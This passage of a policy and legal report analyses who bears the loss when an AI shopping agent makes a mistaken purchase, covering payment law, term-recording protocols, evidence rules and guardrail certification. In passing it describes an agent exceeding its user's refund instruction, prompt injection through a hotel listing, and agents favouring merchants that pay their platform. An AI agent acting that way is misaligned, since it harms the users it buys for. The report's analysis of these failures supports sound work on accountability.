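That figure is probably too pessimistic for practical purposes. A shopper would assume that sales tax is well below 25%, but the rules allowed no outside knowledge of tax rates. The scan also stopped before the checkout, where many shops calculate the total. When an AI model re-rated 192 verdicts on terms, it agreed with the rules on 62% of them, and most of the errors made merchants look worse than they were. The team estimates that correcting these errors would change the average terms score by only one to three points out of 100 among merchants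 with enough data to rank.

For a hotel, a missing tax figure can matter as much as a missing refund condition. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that US rules let a hotel leave government charges out of the advertised total as long as it discloses them before the customer agrees to pay. A $385 room with a 10% tax costs $423.50, which also exceeds the $400 cap.

The team looked more closely at four large merchants: an airline, a resort, a subscription service and a hotel. None published enough to confirm that an offer met the buyer's conditions. The airline promised penalty-free cancellation within 24 hours on one page but stated on another that part of the fare was not refundable. The hotel gave its cancellation terms only in the reservation confirmation, which arrives after the agent has committed to the booking. An agent told to book a refundable room there would have had to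 guess whether the room was refundable or abandon the booking.

At all four merchants, the only record of the terms displayed before the agent committed was the agent's own. None of the merchants had signed an offer by then. An agent's own record is the weakest class of evidence in a dispute, and it comes from the side whose conduct is in question. A signed checkout or a confirmation email might have strengthened the evidence, but the assessment ended before either could appear.

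Four merchants, each observed once with one set of conditions, are too few to generalize from. The single AI assistant that rated them had also helped write the rating rules, and outsiders can't repeat the assessments because the team doesn't name the merchants. The study doesn't show that unclear terms cause disputes. All of its authors work for Evolutionairy AI, which develops RAILS and has a commercial interest in assessing merchants, so a finding that evidence is missing supports the case for their product. A commercial partner of the company also supplied two of the three lists behind the sample of 330.

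### Recording the terms the agent accepted

The Legal Context Protocol is an attempt to give both sides a better record of the terms. It is maintained by Integra Ledger, a technology company, and the American Arbitration Association, which resolves disputes outside court.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a way to check which terms applied to a purchase. Before committing, the agent fetches the terms and compares their hash with the one the seller quoted for that transaction. The hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can hash its own copy and show that the result matches the recorded hash, without relying on the other side's records.

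With such a record for the $385 room, the user could show that the operator's agent accepted non-refundable terms against instructions, and the hotel could show that the agent had those terms before it paid. The Association says the protocol makes it possible to prove what an agreement was, but doesn't make the agreement enforceable.

Accounts differ on whether the protocol can also stop a purchase. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. According to the American Arbitration Association, the protocol sits outside the payment path and doesn't slow or block a deal. The Association helps run the standard, so its account is more reliable here.

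How much the protocol proves depends on which parts a merchant adopts. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a draft from before the public launch, requires just one thing, a file on the merchant's website with a link to its terms. Legal Context Protocol describes four levels:

- At level 1, the agent can find the terms, and going ahead counts as consent.
- Level 2 adds a hash of the terms.
- Level 3 adds a signature, which shows that a particular party accepted them.
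- Level 4 connects the terms to services such as escrow and dispute resolution.

A hotel that stops at level 1 makes its terms easier to find but leaves no evidence of what they were in October. A hash helps only if it covers the terms of the rate the agent booked, not just the hotel's general policy.

### Checks made years later

A court may examine the same records long after the bank has closed the dispute. By then, a company may have revoked its keys or deleted its code, and researchers may have found flaws in the algorithms.

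**Revoked keys.** A thief who steals the hotel's signing key can backdate a checkout, just as with an operator's receipts, so the court needs outside evidence that the signature existed before the theft. AP2 may already provide this evidence. On the day of the booking, the credential provider received a Payment Mandate containing the hash of the hotel's signed checkout, and a checkout forged later won't match that hash. This works if the credential provider kept the mandate and is independent of the operator.

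If the hotel retired the key for routine reasons, signatures made with it before then remain valid. The court therefore needs to know when the revocation took effect and why, and should keep that information with the signature.

An attestation identifies the guardrail only by its measurement. To find out what the guardrail did, somebody needs its source code and the tools to rebuild it into a file with the same measurement. If the operator has deleted both, the attestation will still verify, but it will show only that some unknown program ran. The weights of a fraud classifier or the program that verifies a zero-knowledge proof can be lost in the same way. AP2 puts a version number in the name of each mandate format so that verifiers can tell old mandates from new ones, but somebody still has to keep the rules for the old ones.

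A flaw in a signature scheme could let an attacker forge signatures without stealing a key. AP2 asks merchants to sign checkouts with a scheme such as ECDSA, and according to UCP's page, version 0.2 requires ECDSA. If ECDSA were broken, a forger could produce a checkout with any refund terms and a signature that would verify as the hotel's. The hash at the credential provider would still expose the forgery, provided the hash function was still secure.

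If a flaw in the hash function let someone find a second checkout with the same hash as an existing one, a party could swap the terms after the purchase. A lesser flaw might only let someone create two new checkouts with the same hash. To exploit that, a dishonest hotel would have to prepare both versions before the booking.

This concern became more pressing on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. They don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

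The statement doesn't name an algorithm, so a bank can't tell from it whether ECDSA or any hash function is affected. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

A signature from October 2026 may be unreliable even if nobody had announced a problem by then, because the flaws already existed. An independent party's copy is stronger evidence if the party had it before anyone could exploit the flaws. Outsiders don't know when that became possible, so the earliest dated copies are the most valuable.

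Whoever keeps the evidence can protect it by renewing it before the old signature algorithm is broken. A timestamp service uses a strong hash function to hash the file together with its old signature, then signs the hash and the date with a newer scheme. Suppose that in 2027 the bank renews the hotel's checkout this way, using a post-quantum signature, and somebody breaks ECDSA in 2032. A court in 2033 can verify the newer signature and see that the checkout existed in 2027. The court still can't rule out a forgery made between the booking and the renewal, which is a reason to renew early.

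To limit the work of renewal, a bank could put a whole day's dispute files into a Merkle tree and have the service sign only the root. It could repeat this whenever the current scheme starts to look weak.

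## Who bears the loss, and how much the evidence counts

Even if every record of the $385 booking is genuine and the operator can prove that its refund check ran, the bank can't tell from this who should bear the loss. Under payment law, that depends mostly on other facts, such as whether the user gave the agent access to the account and whether the hotel supplied the room it sold. A bank may have to refund a payment that passed every check, and a user may have to bear a loss even though the operator skipped one.

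*AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, which argues that software can't own property or owe money under US law, so the loss from an agent's mistake has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform or another legal person.

### Debit cards and bank transfers in the United States

Regulation E is the federal rule for electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. The regulation, reprinted in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, defines a payment as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments by anyone the consumer gave an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make payments. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau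 (CFPB) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* covers the case closest to an AI agent that disobeys its user. If a consumer gives a card to a family member or co-worker who then goes beyond what the consumer authorized, the consumer is "fully liable" until they notify the bank.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability*, a consumer normally loses no more than $50 to an unauthorized payment. The limit can rise to $500 if the consumer waits more than two business days to report a lost or stolen card. The bank also doesn't have to refund losses that it can show the consumer would have prevented by reporting a problem within 60 days of the statement. A user who promptly reported the $385 room charge would get back at least $335 if the payment counted as unauthorized, and nothing under this rule if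 it didn't.

In court, the bank has to prove that the user authorized the payment, but it may only need to show that the user gave the agent access. A signed mandate is good evidence of that. If the mandate includes the refund condition, the user can prove that the agent exceeded its authority, but under the CFPB's comment the user is fully liable in that case. The mandate could therefore help the user's case against the operator or the hotel but hurt their case against the bank. The bank could also argue that the user received a benefit, since the room is available to use.

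The comment's examples are people, and it is unclear how it applies to software. A bank could argue that the user bears the loss either because the agent is just a tool, so the user made the payment, or because the operator is the "person" who received access. The user might reply that they never gave anyone an access device, because in a service like ChatGPT Wallet the card network issues the token and the agent never sees the real card details. That reply seems weak if the user added the card so that the agent could pay with it.

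The user might have a better argument based on the mandate's expiry time. If the user's bank is also the credential provider, it holds a signed statement of when the agent's authority ends. The user could argue that this statement is the required notice for any payment after that time. The comment doesn't cover notice given in advance, or a mandate that allows only some purchases.

Lawyers disagree more about who should worry than about how uncertain the law is. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. However, the exception for people who were given access may limit that liability, at least when the customer set up the agent. Financial services attorneys expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

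### Credit cards

Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for credit cards, uses a broader concept of authority. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorized only if the person had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority roughly means that the cardholder's own conduct gave others good reason to believe the person could use the card. State law determines whether it exists. A cardholder who lends a card to someone who then overspends is also liable under Regulation Z, until the cardholder notifies the card issuer.

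A mandate might help more with a credit card than with a debit card. If the hotel received a signed refund condition, it had less reason to believe that the agent could book a non-refundable room. But a bank would cite the rule about a person who exceeds their authority, and the user would have to persuade a court that the hotel's knowledge matters.

A cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorized credit card use, and for nothing if someone orders online with only the card number and the details printed on the card. As with debit cards, the U.S. Code requires the issuer to prove that the use was authorized.

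The two rules also differ in how they treat fraud, which matters if a malicious web page takes control of an agent. The debit comment covers a person who "obtained the access device" through fraud. An attacker who hides instructions in a hotel listing may never obtain the card or the token, because the agent makes the payment. The credit card comment also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, which fits a hijacked agent better. Under either rule, a user claiming fraud on a purchase that looks authorized would need evidence of what the agent read before it paid, which an audit trail could provide.

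Credit card users can also dispute a charge they did authorize. *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, from the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that the issuer may have two separate obligations when a customer has a dispute with a merchant.

One is to investigate billing errors. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, these include charges for goods or services that the consumer "or the consumer's designee" didn't accept, or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. The wrong quantity, a late delivery or a different product can qualify. Poor quality doesn't qualify if the consumer accepted the goods.

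If the hotel's checkout promised free cancellation and the hotel later refused it, the user would have a good case. In the running example, though, the checkout offered a non-refundable room and the hotel supplied one. The hotel could add that the agent was the user's designee and accepted the room. If the mandate included the refund condition, the user could reply that the hotel knew the agent wasn't allowed to accept this rate. State law determines what counts as acceptance, so the answer may vary by state.

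The issuer must also hear claims that the cardholder could bring against the merchant. The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle with the merchant, and can withhold only what they still owe on the purchase. The purchase must usually exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. For a hotel booked online, state law again decides where the purchase took place. A user who has already paid the card bill, or has no valid complaint against the hotel, recovers nothing this way.

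Debit card users have fewer options. Under the U.S. Code, the errors that a bank must resolve include unauthorized and incorrect transfers, omissions from a statement and calculation mistakes, but not services that differ from what the parties agreed. A user would have to argue that the $385 transfer was "incorrect", which is difficult when the hotel charged the price shown at its checkout.

A user can lose a billing error dispute by missing the deadline. The notice has to reach the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. If the issuer sent that statement on 31 October, the notice has to arrive by 30 December. The protection against unauthorized use doesn't depend on this deadline.

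The issuer then has two full billing cycles, and never more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. During that time the user can withhold the disputed amount. Afterward, the issuer can't reverse a refund even if new evidence shows there was no error. If the operator takes four months to produce its log, an issuer that gave the user the benefit of the doubt can't reverse the $385 refund, however convincing the log is.

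### Bank contracts and card network rules

Banks can't use their contracts to remove these protections. *Card Disputes Outline* (2023), a training document from Utah's Credit Unions, reminds staff of this and adds that Visa's rules don't affect a bank's duties under either regulation. It also tells them that the consumer will win much of the time and that they should get used to it.

California is examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents access their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Such a term shouldn't deprive a customer of a refund for a legally unauthorized payment, and it adds little if the customer is liable anyway. It probably has the most effect when liability is unclear, because a customer who reads "you are responsible for your agent" may not bother to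 complain.

Card network rules mainly determine which business pays. In a chargeback, the user's bank sends a disputed payment back through the network, and the merchant can contest this with evidence. A signed mandate could help the hotel keep its $385. But the law might still require the bank to refund the user, in which case the bank would bear the loss.

These procedures were built for other kinds of failure. Wagman writes that they may offer remedies but don't clearly establish who should bear the loss when the agent judged badly but the purchase was authorized and the merchant delivered it. Mastercard did not name anyone when *Fortune* asked.

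### The European rule on recorded payments

EU law deals more directly with what a payment record can prove. Under Article 72 of the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), if a customer denies authorizing a payment, the payment provider must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded the payment and that no technical failure affected it. Even then, the recorded use of a card or other payment instrument does not by itself necessarily prove that the customer authorized the payment, acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent.

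The word "necessarily" means courts can still find a record sufficient when other evidence supports it, such as a mandate signed on the user's own device. But a bank can't rely on a log entry alone.

Article 72 helps most when the user denies having authorized the payment at all. In the hotel case, the user admits telling the agent to spend up to $400. The dispute is about whether that consent covered a non-refundable room, and evidence about authentication can't resolve that.

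The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* explains. The regulation will apply directly in every member state. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the rule on recorded payments in Article 55. Negotiators have since agreed a final compromise text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April. Banks should take the exact wording from that text rather than the proposal.

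The text isn't law yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), but Parliament still has to vote. In May, the chair of the responsible committee said she would recommend accepting the text without changes.

Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (April 2026) forecast that most of the new rules would apply in the first half of 2028, 21 months after they enter into force. That timetable depended on publication by early summer 2026, which didn't happen. If the regulation entered into force in February 2027, most of the rules would apply from November 2028. Until they apply, disputes about agents' payments in the EU will mostly fall under the old rule.

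### Who should pay

A New York enforcement attorney argued at The Clearing House's annual conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The large banks that own The Clearing House, which runs payment systems, would benefit from such a rule.

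There is a good case for making the AI provider bear the loss. The operator can fix a faulty refund check for every user at once, while users and banks can't inspect it. But "AI provider" could mean the operator or the company that made the underlying model. Unless a flaw in the model caused the mistake, the operator seems the better choice, because it decides which instructions, tools and guardrails surround the model.

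The rule could also encourage operators to record as few instructions as possible, since they would pay only when an agent exceeded the recorded ones. If a user asked for "a refundable room for at most $400" and the agent recorded only the $400 limit, the operator would not have to pay when the agent booked a nonrefundable room for $400 or less. The user's original words would therefore have to count, as well as the mandate that the agent drafted from them.

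Wagman distinguishes authority to spend from authority to judge. A signed mandate can show what the user approved, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. Wagman would settle in advance who pays when judgment fails, for example the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The table applies this test to several versions of the hotel case. The answers are debatable, but they depend heavily on where the mistake happened.

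| What went wrong | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The user asked for "a good room" and never mentioned refunds | User |
| The agent dropped the refund condition before the user signed | Operator |
| The mandate included the condition and the hotel ignored it | Hotel |
| The hotel's listing promised free cancellation but its checkout did not | Hotel |
| The room cost $415 and the wallet ignored the $400 cap | Credential provider |

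Wagman cites the switch to chip cards as a precedent. The card industry made whichever party had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave businesses a powerful reason to upgrade. A similar rule could make an operator or merchant bear losses if it doesn't support signed mandates. The rule would be easy to apply, because it would only require checking whether a mandate exists. It would not help when an agent follows a valid mandate but chooses badly.

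Agents may also serve interests other than the user's. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change, and an agent whose platform earns money from hotels has a conflict of interest that the user can't see. A proof that the refund check ran wouldn't show that the agent had ranked a hotel first because the hotel paid. Wagman wants enforceable rules on disclosure and on whose interests agents serve. Wagman also doubts that the companies now writing the payment protocols will settle liability, since each would prefer that someone else bear the loss. Wagman founded Integria AI and may have a commercial interest in the outcome.

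One reason to leave losses with users is that they choose the agent, give it access and set its limits. A rule that refunded every mistaken purchase would also invite false claims. Someone whose plans had changed could say that the agent was never supposed to book a non-refundable room, and a bank without the original instruction couldn't tell whether that was true. Banks have an interest in this argument because they may have to pay the refunds. The argument is strongest when the user saw and approved the final purchase, and weakest when the operator advertised a check so that users wouldn't have to review purchases themselves.

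It makes sense for merchants to bear the loss when they hide their terms or accept a purchase that breaks a mandate. This is harder to justify when a hotel clearly advertised a room as non-refundable and never received the user's condition. Hotels that had to pay for other companies' mistakes would have good reason to block agents altogether, as United Airlines plans to do.

Officials haven't settled the matter. In June, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, signaled that the agency was working out how existing consumer protections should apply to agents, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, worried that month about whether the law was ready for "a payment [that] goes off the rails", according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions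 around liability and consumer protection* (2026). In August, NCLC (2026), a consumer advocacy group, urged a congressional committee to monitor how consumer protection law is applied to agents.

Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, said it wasn't clear who would have to fix the problem if an agent hallucinated and bought something nobody wanted (interview in TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*).

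### How a valid proof can help or hurt the user

Good evidence can help a user who would otherwise have only their own word. As the previous section explained, an attestation that covers both the instruction and the hotel's checkout can show that the mistake came from the operator's refund check. The user may still have no claim against the bank, but could argue that the operator failed to provide the check it advertised. Without the attestation, the user would have to prove this from the operator's log.

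The same attestation could work against the user if the operator describes it selectively. The operator could truthfully say, "Our certified safety check approved this purchase," and a busy bank employee may take that as evidence that the user got what they asked for. Banks have made a similar mistake with PIN records, as an earlier section described. A newer and more impressive proof could make the mistake harder to challenge, because few users can afford an expert to explain what the attestation leaves out.

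The remedy is to ask which disputed fact each piece of evidence bears on. Proof that the check ran is relevant to whether the operator kept its promise to users, but almost irrelevant to whether this user wanted a non-refundable room.

US credit card rules offer some protection against a bank that accepts the operator's proof too readily. An issuer has to conduct a reasonable investigation before it rejects a billing error claim or holds a cardholder liable for unauthorized use. The CFPB suggests steps such as comparing the purchase with the cardholder's usual spending, checking where the goods went, and asking what authority the person who used the card had. The first two were designed to catch thieves. A hotel room that an agent booked in the user's own name, in a city they often visit, would look normal on both, so the question about authority matters most for agents.

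### Getting machine records into court

Most disputes about a sum as small as $385 will end at the bank or in a small claims court, where the rules of evidence are usually relaxed. In larger cases, the party that offers a record must first get it admitted as evidence.

In US federal courts, the party offering a record as evidence must show that the record is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party can do this by describing the system that produced the record and showing that the system produces accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying. The rule also allows certified copies of electronic data, which an expert would typically verify by comparing the hashes of the copy and the original.

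An operator could probably get a signed, hash-linked log through this step fairly easily, but the certificate establishes only that the record is authentic. The user can still argue that the entry "refund check passed" is wrong, that the extract is incomplete, or that the check read the wrong page.

Hearsay is another possible objection. A court generally can't rely on a statement made outside court as proof that the statement is true. Regular business records are an exception, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Records that a machine produces without human input may not be hearsay at all. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a marker and coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically were not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion. The court treated concerns about a machine's accuracy as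 a matter for the rules on authentication.

This reasoning suits the time on a payment record better than a fraud classifier's verdict, which is closer to an opinion. Proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence when no expert presents it. For a refund check, a court applying those standards could usefully ask how often the model misreads cancellation terms and whether anyone had tested it on hotel bookings.

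English courts presume that computers work correctly, so a user who challenges an operator's log would have to find signs of a fault in a system that only the operator can inspect. Postmasters faced the same difficulty in the Horizon cases. A signed checkout or a receipt from another company could provide evidence against the log without access to the operator's system.

### Whether missing proof should count against the operator

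An operator that has no proof may have skipped the check, lost the record or never used software that could produce one. Existing US law covers only some of these cases. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to a party if the records cannot be replaced and the party should have preserved them for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and intended to keep them from the other side. The rule applies only to records that once existed, so it does not cover an operator that never created an attestation.

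There is a strong argument for going further, because the operator chooses what to record and adding a signed log entry takes almost no effort. If operators faced no penalty for missing evidence, those with the worst guardrails would have the most reason not to keep any. Users can't supply the missing evidence because they can't see the check run.

A blanket rule would go too far, however. Attestation requires particular hardware, and proofs for large models are still slow, so a small operator with an excellent refund check might have neither and would fare worse than an operator with a useless check and a valid attestation. Even if the check never ran, the user might have wanted the room the agent booked.

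It would be fairer to count missing evidence only against the claim it should have supported. If the operator advertised a refund check and can't produce even a dated log entry, a court or bank could assume the check did not run. If the operator promised an attestation with every payment, a missing one would justify the same assumption. The user would still have to show that they asked for a refundable room, perhaps with a screenshot of the instruction.

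Users also need some protection from the reverse problem, because many of them will have kept no records. Under US credit card rules, an issuer can't automatically deny a claim because the cardholder failed to provide something it asked for, but it may reasonably close the investigation if it has no other way to learn the facts. A bank that asked a user for a signed mandate and didn't get one would therefore have to look at the other evidence before denying the claim.

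In a US debit card dispute, the bank has to prove that the user authorized the payment, but the operator holds the instruction and the log. The bank may therefore bear the loss because it lacks evidence it never controlled. A bank could protect itself by letting operators use its cards only if they agree to hand over their records within, say, 30 days of a complaint. That would leave the bank time to examine the records before the deadline for a credit card dispute as well.

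## Who sets the standards, keeps the records and may see them

A bank can require an operator to hand over its records, but that won't help if the operator deleted them after a month. The bank also can't judge a safety check on refunds without some idea of how well a good one performs. Somebody has to decide which safety checks are adequate, who certifies them, how long records must be kept and who may demand them. For now, companies mostly decide these things themselves, through contracts and technical specifications. No American, EU or British law in force deals specifically with purchases by agents, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026*, a guide from Chargeflow, which handles chargebacks for merchants.

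### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States to admit agents chosen by their users, on the same terms as the users themselves. In return, the agents would have duties like those of a trustee.

The June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require an agent to:

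- keep real-time records of its actions for the user and provide them on request, except for records the user has told it to delete;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

No contract or consent screen could waive these duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same main parts in the version of the bill that Warner introduced.

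Under the draft AI AGENT Act, an operator would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agent could use a platform's interface. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* presents this as a way to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful software. The FTC could accept an operator's own declaration, and the FTC or a certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent must wait for the result, so an agent might be able to make purchases for about six months based only on its operator's declaration.

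The bill would also give NIST, the standards agency, 180 days to identify open protocols, or write model standards where none exist. These would cover credentials that limit an agent's powers and that the user can revoke, as well as ways to verify an agent's identity and registration, communicate a revocation immediately, and create auditable records of what agents do. NIST has started related work, but its draft concept paper from February 2026 leaves consumer agents for later, as Luitel explains in Fortune. The initial effort covers agents inside organizations, which have more control over the agents and the systems they use.

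The bill would let the user demand the operator's record of the $385 room booking. That record might not include the refund check, because the draft covers "actions taken on the user's behalf" and an operator could argue that an internal check isn't one. The duties also apply only to agents that a user has authorized to deal with a large platform. A booking through a big travel site might qualify, but one on a small hotel's own website probably wouldn't.

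Luitel reads the bill as not expressly requiring a verifiable chain of evidence across the companies involved. The bill requires the agent, but not the merchant or the payment service, to keep records. A user could therefore get a complete record from the operator and still be unable to connect it to the charge. The bill also doesn't determine who bears losses. It would have a group of agencies propose ways to prevent harm from agents' mistakes, but only harm to businesses and the government.

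The bill is not law. Warner is its only sponsor, and the Senate has referred it to the Commerce Committee, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee, blocked another of Warner's AI bills in September, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Democrats will control both chambers from January and are preparing AI legislation on consumer safeguards and liability, but EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, names no specific bill.

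### Which guardrails count as adequate

Operators could set their own standards. They know their agents best and can change a check within hours when somebody finds a way around it. But strict checks also stop some legitimate bookings, which costs operators sales and gives them a reason to set low standards.

A card network can more easily enforce a standard, because it can refuse tokens to agents that don't meet it. Networks know a lot about fraud, but booking a room with the wrong refund terms isn't fraud, and the network may lose nothing when an agent does it. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what an agent's provider does. If so, Visa has little financial reason to insist on good refund checks.

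An industry body could spread the cost of writing and testing a standard across many companies. The FIDO working group on agent payments already includes the main ones. But its specifications concern what the user authorized, and de Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that signed mandates work only where a merchant has adopted them. A body run by payment companies may also be slow to adopt a requirement that costs its members money.

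Lawmakers can set a general duty, such as the AI AGENT Act's "ordinarily prudent person" standard. This covers problems that nobody predicted, but an operator might learn only in a dispute whether its check was good enough. Lawmakers can also write specific rules. According to Chargeflow, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 that would let consumers decide how freely agents may buy, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in the proposal's chapter on digital fairness. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. That criticism seems fair for agents, because a user can set a refund condition but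 can't see whether the agent's check would catch a violation.

A useful standard would state how well a check must perform on a particular task. For example, it might require a check on bookings to catch 95% of those that break the user's refund condition and wrongly stop no more than 5% of the rest. If an agent proposed 1,000 bookings and 100 broke the condition, a check that just met this standard would let 5 bad bookings through and stop 45 good ones. A check that caught only 54% of the bad bookings, the rate Jin and colleagues measured for a classifier on chat messages, would let 46 through.

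Whether 45 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the agent responds to them. If it asks the user to confirm, each one delays the user by a few seconds. If it abandons the booking, some users will lose the room they wanted. A standard for refund checks should therefore cover the response to an alarm as well as the alarm itself.

### Who certifies them

Self-certification is cheap and fast, and a false declaration can give a regulator grounds to act. But self-certification gives little assurance beyond the operator's advertisement, which already promised a refund check. Certification by a government agency would be more credible, though the agency would need staff who can test AI systems. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026), a law professor, also questions whether the FTC is independent enough to run the registration scheme, now that the Supreme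 Court has upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners.

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would let the FTC recognize private, independent certifiers that publish their standards and assess agents periodically. A certificate in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent complies with its duties, so the FTC would assume compliance unless someone produced evidence against it. This would give operators a reason to seek certification, but it could make a weak certificate hard to challenge, since the operator holds most of the evidence.

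The draft bars certifiers that a single operator or platform owns or controls, or that get most of their revenue from one. A certifier that gets a third of its income from each of three clients would pass this test, even though it couldn't easily afford to lose any of them by failing them. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling. A regulator could reduce the conflict by assigning certifiers to operators instead of letting operators choose.

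Certifiers also have to decide what to examine. Under the US auditing standard AS 2201, auditors of company accounts test both a control's design (whether it could prevent or detect an error if people applied it properly) and its operation (whether people actually apply it that way). An attestation for every booking would be strong evidence that the refund check operates, but it wouldn't show that the check can recognize a non-refundable rate. Operators should therefore pair proof that a check ran with tests of whether it works. This conclusion is sound, although audit firms have a commercial interest in it because they sell such tests.

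The tests have to be fairly large. If a refund check catches all of 20 non-refundable rates in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a check that misses 14% would pass such a test about one time in twenty:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The check would have to catch about 300 in a row to show with the same confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. The test pages should also resemble the pages of the hotels that the agent's users book.

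An update to a guardrail can make its test results obsolete. A certificate should contain the hash of the version the certifier tested, so a bank can compare it with the version named in an attestation. An operator that updates its guardrail every week can't wait for a new audit each time. The certifier could instead run an automated test on every version and keep the test pages secret.

Certifying that an agent serves its user is much harder. Goodman points out that a reliable record of why an agent acted isn't technically available yet, and that an agent's mistake about what a user wants may be hard to tell from favoritism towards a platform. A certifier can test a refund check against known answers, but it has none for whether the agent should have picked a cheaper hotel farther from the beach.

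### How long the evidence lasts

AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep mandates and receipts, and the AI AGENT Act's June draft requires records of an agent's actions without setting a period. Other rules set periods, but most of them don't apply to the operator of a shopping agent.

| Rule or time limit | Period | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, automatic logs | At least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems |
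| US Regulations E and Z, evidence of compliance | Two years | Banks, card issuers and others subject to these rules |
| US securities rules, business communications | Three years | Brokers |
| FINRA's default for records without another period | Six years | Brokers |
| Lawsuits over ordinary contracts in England | Six years | Anyone who sues; no duty to keep records |

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The system's provider and its deployer, the organization that uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

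An ordinary shopping agent probably doesn't fall under these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, with an exemption for fraud detection, but not buying goods or booking hotels. The $385 booking on an existing card would therefore not be high-risk, but if the agent offered to pay for the room in installments and assessed whether the user could afford them, that part could be.

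Even for systems that qualify, the duties don't apply yet. The Commission proposed an amendment on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The final version postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as toys.

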